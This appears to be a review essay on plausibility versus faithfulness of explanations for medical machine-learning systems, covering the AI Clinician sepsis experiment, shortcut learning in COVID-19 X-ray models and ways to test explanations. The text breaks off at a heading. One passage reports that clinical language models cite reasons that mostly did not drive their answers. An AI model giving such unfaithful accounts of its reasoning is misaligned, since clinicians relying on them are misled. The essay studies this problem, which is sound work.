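# Do familiar explanations persuade clinicians more than accurate but unfamiliar patterns found by machine learning?

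## How the question arose, and the terms needed to ask it

Machine learning systems in medicine learn statistical relations from past patients' records and use them to predict an illness, a risk or the effect of a treatment. Clinicians usually cannot see how such a system produced its output, so developers often add an explanation, meaning information shown to the user about why the system gave a particular prediction or recommendation. Many clinicians judge an explanation by whether it fits what they know of medicine, but one reason to use machine learning is that it can find patterns nobody had noticed. A clinician may therefore think an explanation is wrong when it correctly reports such a pattern, or right when it gives textbook reasons, whether or not the system used them.

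The question in this form comes from an experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They measured how far 86 intensive care doctors changed their prescriptions for sepsis when they saw advice from a system called the AI Clinician. Three of the five authors had helped to build that system.

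### The AI Clinician and the sepsis experiment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that follows a severe infection. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs may stop getting enough blood. Besides antibiotics, the two main treatments are fluid through a vein, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes international guidelines, suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and a vasopressor if the pressure stays low after initial fluid. It rates the evidence for this order as very low certainty. Within limits, no one knows how much of each treatment a particular patient needs.

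In 2018, a group centred on Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a system designed to learn those doses from hospital records. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that earns the most reward in the long run. The developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive care patients into four-hour blocks, and a clustering algorithm grouped blocks with similar patient measurements into 750 "states". For each state, the system compares up to 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose (five levels of each) and picks the one with the best estimated outcome, counting survival as a reward and death as a penalty. A new patient gets the recommendation for the nearest state.

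Doctors at the bedside guide treatment largely by blood pressure and similar readings, whereas the system's target is survival at 90 days. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend that choice by citing evidence that treatment can improve the short-term numbers and leave patients worse off later. On average, the system recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. The developers limited how far it could depart from usual practice by allowing only doses that doctors had used fairly often in similar patients. They also called it a proof of concept, not a device ready for clinical use. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry entry for a study of the system running live at the bedside, lists the study as "not yet enrolling".

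In the 2023 experiment each doctor worked through 16 trials on a computer, the first four for practice, and entered a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the patient's next hour. The researchers had chosen 24 patients from the records. Every doctor met all four arms of the experiment, on different patients:

- the patient's data alone (the baseline);
- the data plus the spread of doses that other doctors had prescribed for patients in the same state;
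- the data plus the AI Clinician's recommended doses, as text;
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation, which listed the five top-ranked variables behind the patient's assignment to a state.

Different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, so the researchers could compare doses for each patient across arms. Relative to baseline, the fluid dose shifted by 70 ml/h with peer information, 90 ml/h with AI advice and 85 ml/h with AI advice plus the explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, respectively. Both AI arms differed significantly from baseline on both drugs, while the peer arm did not differ significantly on either. Adding the explanation did not substantially change the effect of the advice. These figures count a change in either direction as a shift, so they show that doctors prescribed differently but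 not whether they prescribed better, and no one knows the correct dose for these patients.

Several doctors commented afterwards that the variables in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues saw a paradox in this, because part of machine learning's strength is finding patterns that clinicians cannot perceive. If clinicians judge an explanation by its physiological plausibility, they wrote, one built on patterns they do not usually see in practice would "probably not" persuade them.

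That answer was a conjecture, which the experiment did not test because no arm compared a plausible explanation with an implausible one. Nagendran and colleagues offer other reasons why the explanation added so little. The advice alone may already have influenced everyone it was going to influence, the list may have been too basic to persuade, or doctors facing one demanding case after another may have settled early into a habit of using or skipping the explanation.

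The list itself had another problem. The system ranked variables by how close the patient's value was to the average of the state, so a variable could rank first simply because the patient was typical of the group in that respect. The list explained why the system had grouped this patient with certain others, but a doctor who read it next to a recommended dose could easily mistake it for the reason for that dose. The complaints about implausibility may therefore have had little to do with unfamiliar medical patterns.

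Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found a similar reaction when 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a rebuilt AI Clinician. One could not see why low blood urea nitrogen (a blood test that doctors mostly read as a sign of kidney function) should favour starting fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice. Here too, the chart explained how the patient was grouped but not why the treatment was chosen.

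### The terms, with one patient

A hypothetical case helps define the terms. A woman with sepsis has low blood pressure and rising lactate, a substance that accumulates in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A machine learning system recommends giving her a vasopressor immediately, with little fluid, mainly because patients in the records with her level of blood urea nitrogen did better on that treatment.

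A feature importance explanation is a list on the screen that scores how much each input contributed to the recommendation. For her chest X-ray, the counterpart would be a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. The link between blood urea nitrogen and the benefit of early vasopressors is an unfamiliar pattern, meaning a relation between data and outcome that the model uses but clinicians do not recognise from training or practice. The link may reflect something real about the illness, or it may be an artefact, a pattern that predicts well in the data collected but reflects how people collected them. For example, one laboratory may have reported lower values than another and happened to serve a better-staffed unit. Her reading would then show which unit she was in and have no bearing on how to treat her.

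Unfamiliar advice is different from an unfamiliar explanation. A recommendation to give a vasopressor before fluid will surprise many clinicians, whatever the explanation. One participant told Sivaraman and colleagues, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." A system can also recommend the usual treatment for an unfamiliar reason. An experiment that changes the advice and the explanation at the same time cannot show which one put clinicians off.

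The two central terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. For the woman with sepsis, a list headed by low blood pressure and rising lactate would be plausible, since doctors already use both to guide treatment, but it would not be faithful, because the recommendation came mainly from her blood urea nitrogen. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they treat plausibility as independent of both whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is faithful.

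Papers use these terms slightly differently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) measures plausibility by agreement with medical knowledge, which is usually what makes an explanation convincing but is not quite the same as being convincing. It uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model. Faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation approximates the model's computation and loses some of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

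Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, split an explanation into evidence drawn from the model and an interpretation that gives the evidence meaning. In the sepsis experiment, for example, the five variables could be good evidence of how the system grouped a patient, but a doctor who took them as grounds for the dose added an interpretation that the evidence did not support.

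Trust and reliance describe the user's side. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, follow an older definition of trust as an attitude: the user's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the user's decisions follow the advice. One measure of it is the weight of advice:

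weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

A doctor who planned to give 200 ml/h, saw a recommendation of 100 and settled on 150 moved halfway towards the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0 if the doctor ignores the recommendation and 1 if the doctor adopts it.

Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but so do workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task. Clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study rated the system 0.83 points more useful, on a seven-point scale, when its advice came with a feature explanation rather than as plain text. Yet they chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time with either version. In the 2023 dosing experiment, there was likewise no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the advice.

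Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Judging whether the doctor treating the woman with sepsis is doing either requires knowing whether an early vasopressor is the better treatment for her, which the doctor does not know.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

Calling a machine learning finding accurate may mean that its output is right for a particular patient. A later test can often show whether a diagnosis was right. Judging a treatment is much harder, because the patient receives one dose and nobody observes what another dose would have done. The developers of the AI Clinician used old records to estimate how well its recommendations would work. They averaged patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose doctors had happened to act as the system would have. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very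 difficult. An unfamiliar pattern would change treatment only where the doctors and the system disagree, and they acknowledge that the records support little inference in those cases.

Accuracy can also mean that the pattern holds across new patients. A pattern that holds on average may still lead to bad advice for an individual, and an artefact may predict well for years in the hospital where it arose. Good average performance can also hide poor performance in some types of case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but performed significantly worse in complex cases.

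Or the claim may be that the explanation is faithful, meaning that the reasons it cites drove the output. A right output based on a sound pattern can still come with an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports tests of whether the concepts that language models cited when answering clinical questions had driven their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had, and the highest share for any type of concept was 31.8%, for anatomical findings.

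A faithful explanation can also describe a worthless pattern. If the link with blood urea nitrogen came from the two laboratories, a list with blood urea nitrogen at the top would correctly describe a bad model. An "accurate but unfamiliar" finding, of the kind one would want clinicians to accept, therefore needs both a pattern that holds in new patients, though it will be wrong for some of them, and an explanation that describes that pattern faithfully.

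### Four combinations of faithfulness and plausibility

Rizzo and colleagues treat faithfulness and plausibility as independent, so an explanation can have both, just one, or neither. In each example below, the system recommends a vasopressor and shows the clinician its supposed main reason.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The advice depends on low blood pressure, and the explanation lists low blood pressure. | The advice depends on blood urea nitrogen, and the explanation lists blood urea nitrogen. |
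| **Unfaithful** | The advice depends on blood urea nitrogen, but the explanation lists low blood pressure. | The advice depends on low blood pressure, but the explanation lists blood urea nitrogen. |

The clinician sees only what the explanation lists, and cannot tell from the screen whether the system actually used low blood pressure or blood urea nitrogen. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons attached to it. A doctor who accepts a recommendation to give a vasopressor because the screen lists low blood pressure is in a similar position, and has no reason to investigate the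 pattern that actually produced the advice.

The 2023 conjecture concerns explanations that are faithful but look implausible. A doctor who rejects one may be discarding a sound finding or catching an artefact, and the table doesn't distinguish the two because it omits whether the pattern is real. It is also unclear where the explanations from the sepsis experiment belong in the table. Some doctors found them implausible, but whether they were faithful depends on what they were meant to explain. They may have faithfully explained how the system grouped the patient, but they did not faithfully explain why it chose the dose.

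## Checking whether an unfamiliar pattern is real

An unfamiliar pattern may be real or an artefact. It may also predict outcomes correctly but be dangerous to act on, as when one group of patients did well only because doctors treated them more intensively. Clinicians cannot reliably tell these cases apart by asking whether the pattern makes medical sense. Better checks exist, but each misses some kinds of error.

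### Why plausibility is a poor guide

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The networks could tell men from women with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This means that, given photographs from a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman, the networks would correctly tell which was which 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. According to Poplin and colleagues, nobody had thought this information was present or measurable in retinal images.

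They then made heat maps, using smaller networks trained for the purpose, and asked three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the network was predicting, to note what each map highlighted. In the maps for sex, the ophthalmologists agreed that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was highlighted in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps show a location, but they don't show what differs there between men and women.

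The blood pressure maps show that judging a pattern by its heat map could be misleading. For systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat), 98% of the maps highlighted blood vessels, which a doctor would find reassuring. For diastolic pressure (the low point between beats), 97% highlighted non-specific features, such as the round border of the photograph. The networks accounted for 36% of the variation between patients in systolic pressure and 32% in diastolic pressure. A doctor going by the maps would accept the systolic prediction and reject the diastolic one, although they performed almost equally well. Both figures come from a single dataset, so either signal could still be partly an artefact.

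A plausible heat map can also come from a bad model. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of network that several groups had published for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some of the heat maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or the corners of the picture. A clinician who saw only a map that highlighted the lungs would have had no reason to suspect that most of the model's performance came from artefacts.

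### Testing on data from other hospitals

The usual first check is to run the model, unchanged, on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. A pattern that is an artefact of one hospital's equipment or practices should no longer predict well there.

The COVID-19 detectors failed this check. DeGrave and colleagues had assembled their data the way earlier developers did. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, and the 408 with it came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, so every systematic difference between the two collections matched the diagnosis exactly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

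A drop like this has other possible causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so mild cases with clear lungs did not explain it. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original collections gave the same result, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

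The best-known success used the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors diagnose a weakly pumping heart with an ultrasound scan, which gives the ejection fraction, the share of blood the main chamber pushes out at each beat. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a network on the paired ECGs and scans of 44,959 patients to recognise an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. It reached an AUC of 0.93 in another 52,870 patients. A later review, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, describes this as information about the heart's structure that a human reader cannot extract from the same tracing.

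The finding has held up fairly well elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a device of this kind, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, remained accurate in four US health systems. Another review, *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation*, describes a European test of a model for the same task. In that test, 96% of the patients the model classed as normal were normal, but only 39.9% of those it flagged had a weak heart.

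A real pattern can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Attia and colleagues' network detected 86.3% of the patients with a weak heart and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others. If doctors screened 1,000 people, 50 of whom had the condition, the network would flag about 43 of the 50 and about 136 of the other 950, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

A model that succeeds at other hospitals may still rely on an artefact that those hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, even at new hospitals. If hospitals everywhere tend to use one direction for patients too ill to stand, a model could predict illness from the direction anywhere without detecting any disease. Networks could also recognise the patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help them predict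 COVID-19 wherever it was more common in one sex.

It also matters how different the other data are. Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex in two groups of people kept out of training, but both groups came from sources that had also supplied training images. Still, an artefact would have had to work in both sources, which differed a great deal. One consisted of mostly white British volunteers photographed with one type of camera, and the other of mostly Hispanic patients in the United States who were having diabetic eye checks with a variety of cameras.

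### Removing or altering the suspected input

If someone suspects a particular artefact, they can change it and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the side markers. The marker from the positive image raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The marker from the negative image lowered the log odds in the positive image by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

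This check gives much stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows what the output depends on. But these experiments used only a few images, so they show that the networks could use the markers, not how often they did.

Researchers can also look for artefacts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one known artefact, such as image sharpness, so the method can find only artefacts that someone has thought of. If a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that artefact. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

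Sometimes nobody can work out what to remove. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an early version of Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Radiologists cannot do this. For Black patients the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collections, and 0.96 to 0.98 on other collections. The researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category, so they were not expecting a single anatomical sign of it. They tested a long list of possible sources:

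- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61.
- After they dimmed the brightest areas to hide bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still at least 0.94.
- They divided each image into nine squares and blanked out one at a time. The AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing.
- When they covered the areas that the heat maps had highlighted, it remained above 0.86.
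- Networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

The signal is real in the sense that it holds across hospitals and remains after the researchers removed every suspected cause they could name. They say they still cannot rule out that it comes from many small differences in anatomy, health and imaging practice combined.

A real pattern can still be unsafe to use. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race, leaving the rest unchanged. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network had already picked up information about race while learning to detect disease. This test cannot show whether the network used that information in its diagnoses.

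There is reason to worry that some models use patients' race. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that chest X-ray classifiers consistently missed more disease in under-served groups of patients. A radiologist checking the images could not see whether race had played a part. The practical safeguard is to compare the model's error rates between groups, which works even if nobody identifies the signal the model used.

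### Testing against patient outcomes, not doctors' labels

Developers often train and grade medical models on doctors' diagnoses. If doctors overlook something, a model that detects it will appear wrong. To find out whether the model is right, researchers have to compare its output with what patients experienced or what happened to them later.

For example, radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on an X-ray from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than others, and the grade accounts for little of the difference. Many doctors and researchers therefore looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

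A group of US researchers instead trained a network to predict, from the X-ray, how much pain patients reported. Among 1,295 patients not used in training, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on a 100-point pain scale. The standard grade accounted for 9% of that gap and the network's score for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to correspond to something visible in the knee that the standard grade misses.

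A network that can detect race from an X-ray might have predicted more pain simply because a patient was Black. The researchers checked this by controlling for race, income and education, which only slightly weakened the relation between the network's score and pain. Controlling for 19 features that radiologists already measure, including the standard grade, did not weaken the relation at all. The researchers also trained the network on data from four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it still predicted pain better than the standard grade did. Patients with worse scores were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even when the researchers controlled for their initial pain.

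The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using. Its predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, though this was more than the standard grade's 10%. Using the network's score could make more Black patients eligible for knee replacement, but nobody has shown that the operation would help the additional patients.

In the ECG study, some of the network's apparent false alarms may have been early disease that the scan did not yet show. Among patients whose scans showed no weakness, those whom the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop it later (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). The review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* describes a similar result for a model that predicts death within a year, which had an AUC of 0.85 in 45,285 patients whose ECGs doctors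 had judged normal.

Outcomes can also show that a pattern is real but doesn't improve existing predictions. Poplin and colleagues' model used retinal images to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events over five years, with an AUC of 0.70. SCORE, an ordinary risk calculator, reached 0.72, and combining the two also gave 0.72. The test group had only 105 events, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

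Checking a pattern against patient outcomes removes doctors' opinions from the test, but not the effects of their decisions. Whether a patient survives depends partly on how doctors treated them, and a recorded diagnosis depends on whether someone looked for the disease.

### Asking whether treatment explains the relation

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. A neural network trained on the same records had predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided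 against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same relation, and perhaps others like it that nobody could see.

Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that, with ordinary care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients. Intensive care reduces the figure for asthma to 5%, and every patient with asthma receives it. The records then contain two death rates:

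risk of death with asthma, given the usual treatment = 5%

risk of death without asthma, given the usual treatment = 10%

A model that learns these rates predicts correctly. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs a different number:

risk of death with asthma, if the patient does not get intensive care = 20%

The records contain no patients of that kind, so collecting more data from the same hospital would not help. If the hospital sent patients with asthma home because of the model's prediction, those patients would no longer get the treatment that had made the prediction true.

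A model can predict from any relation that holds in the data, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if the treatment changed. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) warn that clinicians may think an explanation describes a cause when it shows only a correlation.

The earlier checks would not have exposed the problem with the asthma rule. Other hospitals also give patients with asthma extra care, so the relation would hold there. Altering the input would confirm that the model used asthma, and patients' survival would match its predictions. Deleting asthma from the data might not help, since the model could infer it from a patient's inhalers.

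Doctors caught this one because it contradicted something they knew. An implausible pattern gives them a reason to investigate, but they would get no such warning about a variable with no familiar meaning. In the earlier sepsis example, patients with low blood urea nitrogen did better on early vasopressors. If that pattern were wrong, few doctors would notice.

Researchers can investigate such a pattern by asking what doctors did differently for patients with the feature. If the records include treatments, researchers can compare patients who received the same care. They can also check whether the feature was recorded before treatment began, because a value measured afterwards may reflect the treatment. Comparisons between patients can adjust only for what someone wrote down. A doctor may have treated one patient more intensively because that patient looked worse, without recording that impression.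 The comparisons also fail when, as in the invented example, every patient with the feature received the same treatment.

### Testing on future patients

A prospective test applies a fixed model to patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. Testing on old records can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the records may include information that would not have been available when the decision was due, or leave out patients whose data were incomplete. A prospective test exposes both problems, and also shows whether the pattern still holds after changes in equipment, patients and treatment since the developers collected their data.

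In a silent test, clinicians do not see the model's output, so researchers can measure how well it predicts without the output affecting care. The asthma model would have passed such a test, because doctors would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care. To find out whether acting on a pattern helps, researchers have to let some clinicians act on it and compare their patients with others, preferably by assigning the two groups at random. The EAGLE trial tested ECG screening for a weak heart prospectively, and *The Narrative Review* lists it among the first such studies.

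A successful trial does not show that the pattern works for the reason people give. It tests the model, alert, clinicians and follow-up care together, so patients may benefit simply because more of them get a scan. Once clinicians respond to alerts, later records also become harder to interpret. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, the alert will look like a false alarm.

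### Turning an unfamiliar pattern into a named marker

Many of these checks are easier once someone can describe the pattern and measure it without the model. Two recent projects tried to do this by analyzing the internal representations of medical models.

One example concerns Pleiades, a model of human DNA from the company Prima Mente. A second network uses Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from the short fragments of DNA that dead cells leave in the blood. Researchers had linked the disease to chemical tags on DNA, so those were the expected signal. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes finding a different signal in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

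Goodfire's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were closely correlated with DNA fragment length.

To test whether fragment length was enough, the researchers replaced the large model with a simple one. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the training data, from 81 people, and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90% of the samples. A logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on those 11 measures reached an AUC of 0.78 in 25 people from a separate study. Models based on the chemical tags or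 on the types of cell that the DNA came from reached only 0.55 and 0.54.

With 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps with the intervals for the other two models. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect data collection rather than the disease. But now that researchers have identified the pattern, another laboratory can measure fragment lengths directly, vary how it stores or processes the blood, and see whether the difference between patients and healthy people remains.

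Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, did something similar on a much larger scale. They applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, and obtained 4,285 features. They then tested each feature against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after the scan.

That makes 604,185 tests. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 of them would appear significant by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.00000008. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which they call concepts and tried to describe in clinical terms. One concept, described as liver cirrhosis and enlarged veins, predicted later liver cancer in all four groups of patients they studied. That relation is well known, which suggests that the method can find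 real relations.

The researchers then tested the 4,463 associations in patients whose data they had not used to find them. 69.3% held in another group from the original site, and 74.3% held at a second site. At a third site, in another state, they could test only the concepts from scans and reports, and 54.7% of those associations held. Adjusting for patients' other recorded characteristics weakened many associations that reflected general illness. Nearly half of the scan concepts linked to later disease did not appear consistently in the radiologists' reports, so these concepts are the most likely to include something that clinicians overlook.

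Some of the features correspond to tubes, drains and the marks of earlier surgery. A drain on a scan may predict future illness at every hospital, because doctors insert drains in patients who are already very ill. A clinician can recognise such a feature and set it aside once it has been named. Other cases will be harder to spot, because the outcomes in this study are diagnosis codes. A feature may predict a code because it marks the disease, or because it marks patients whom doctors were already following closely and so diagnosed more often.

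## Checking whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible

An explanation needs its own check even when the pattern behind the prediction is sound. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation or by comparing it with reasons that people wrote down in advance. Those reasons reflect how a person would solve the problem, but an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

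An explanation that improves users' decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers that came with meaningful words, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

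### Measuring plausibility

The most direct method is to ask clinicians. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans with a model's help. For each heat map, the surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. Such studies are expensive and can cover only a few explanation methods, so researchers more often have experts mark the important region of each image once, and then calculate how well each heat map matches it. A common measure is

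overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one area

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a 0.90 probability of pneumonia. A radiologist marks 100 pixels where the lung looks cloudy. One explanation method produces a "lung map" that highlights 80 pixels, 60 of them inside the radiologist's area. Together the two areas cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. For the same prediction, another method produces a "corner map" that highlights 68 pixels, mostly near the edge of the picture. Only 8 are in the radiologist's area, so the overlap is 8/160 = 0.05.

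A heat map's score depends on what the expert marks. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that radiologists reading a mammogram also look at the tissue around a lesion, and suggests using eye-tracking to find those areas. The same heat map could score badly against a tight outline of the lesion but well against everything the radiologist looked at.

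Some researchers now use language models to judge explanations. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts which intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It calculates feature importance with SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. A language model then writes an account based on these scores, the patient's notes and medical reference material. A different language model rated these accounts at 0.807 on average, against 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP scores.

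Most of that gap came from ratings of how useful the text was and how well it helped a reader make sense of the case. The written accounts scored 0.852 on plausibility and the SHAP text 0.707, but they almost tied on "faithfulness", at 0.761 and 0.753. The judge rated faithfulness by whether the text matched the supplied contributing factors, not by testing whether those factors drove the model. SHAP's contributions added up to the right total, but many other ways of dividing that total would also add up to it.

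Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave the writing model textbook thresholds and the usual direction of effect for the 18 clinical variables, so it was likely to produce medically sensible prose whatever the predictive model had learned. They report that its accounts still contained invented information and that the judge may be biased. Clinicians have not yet rated the accounts.

### Removing what the explanation highlights

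If a heat map is faithful, the model should depend on the highlighted area. Researchers can test this by blanking the area and running the model again:

effect of removal = original prediction − prediction without the highlighted area

Blanking the area highlighted by the lung map lowers the prediction by only 0.02, from 0.90 to 0.88, while blanking the area highlighted by the corner map lowers it by 0.50, to 0.40. The lung map overlaps ten times as much with the radiologist's marks, but the model apparently made little use of the area it highlights. The corner map looks wrong, but it seems to highlight something the model relied on. That could be an artefact, such as the side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, or a real sign that radiologists do not look for.

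Neither result is conclusive. Suppose pneumonia has clouded both lungs and the lung map highlights only the left one. If the left patch is blanked, the model can still use the right one, so the prediction stays at 0.88. Blanking only the right patch might give 0.87, and blanking both might give 0.30. The model uses both patches, but blanking either one alone makes that patch look unimportant. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that fails here, which is that parts of the input contribute independently.

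Clinical data are often redundant. Blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, for example, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail, so deleting one leaves much of the same information in the other. It helps to remove related inputs together, or to keep only the highlighted ones. If the left patch alone keeps the prediction near 0.90, it was enough for the diagnosis, even though it wasn't necessary.

The large effect for the corner map could also be misleading. An X-ray with a blacked-out area may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may fall simply because the image is strange. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced areas with a blurred copy to keep the image closer to normal, though blurring may leave some of the signal in place. Blanking random areas of the same size can serve as a control, as it did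 for the COVID-19 side markers. If that also brings the prediction down to 0.40, the area in the corner map is no more important than a random one.

*Evaluating Explainability* avoids some of these problems by using synthetic mammograms, which let researchers create the same breast with and without a lesion. It compares two heat-map methods on 150 images, half of them with a lesion. Ablation CAM measures how much parts of the network contribute to the output by switching them off, while Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns of activity in the network. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions better, and blanking the areas they highlighted reduced the detector's accuracy more. The more plausible maps were therefore also more faithful, probably because the detector did rely on the lesions.

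One of the framework's examples is less convincing. Blanking the most strongly highlighted area left the prediction unchanged but greatly altered the heat map, which the paper treats as a sign of higher fidelity. The change in the map shows only that the map responds to the image, not that the prediction depended on the area.

### Randomising the model

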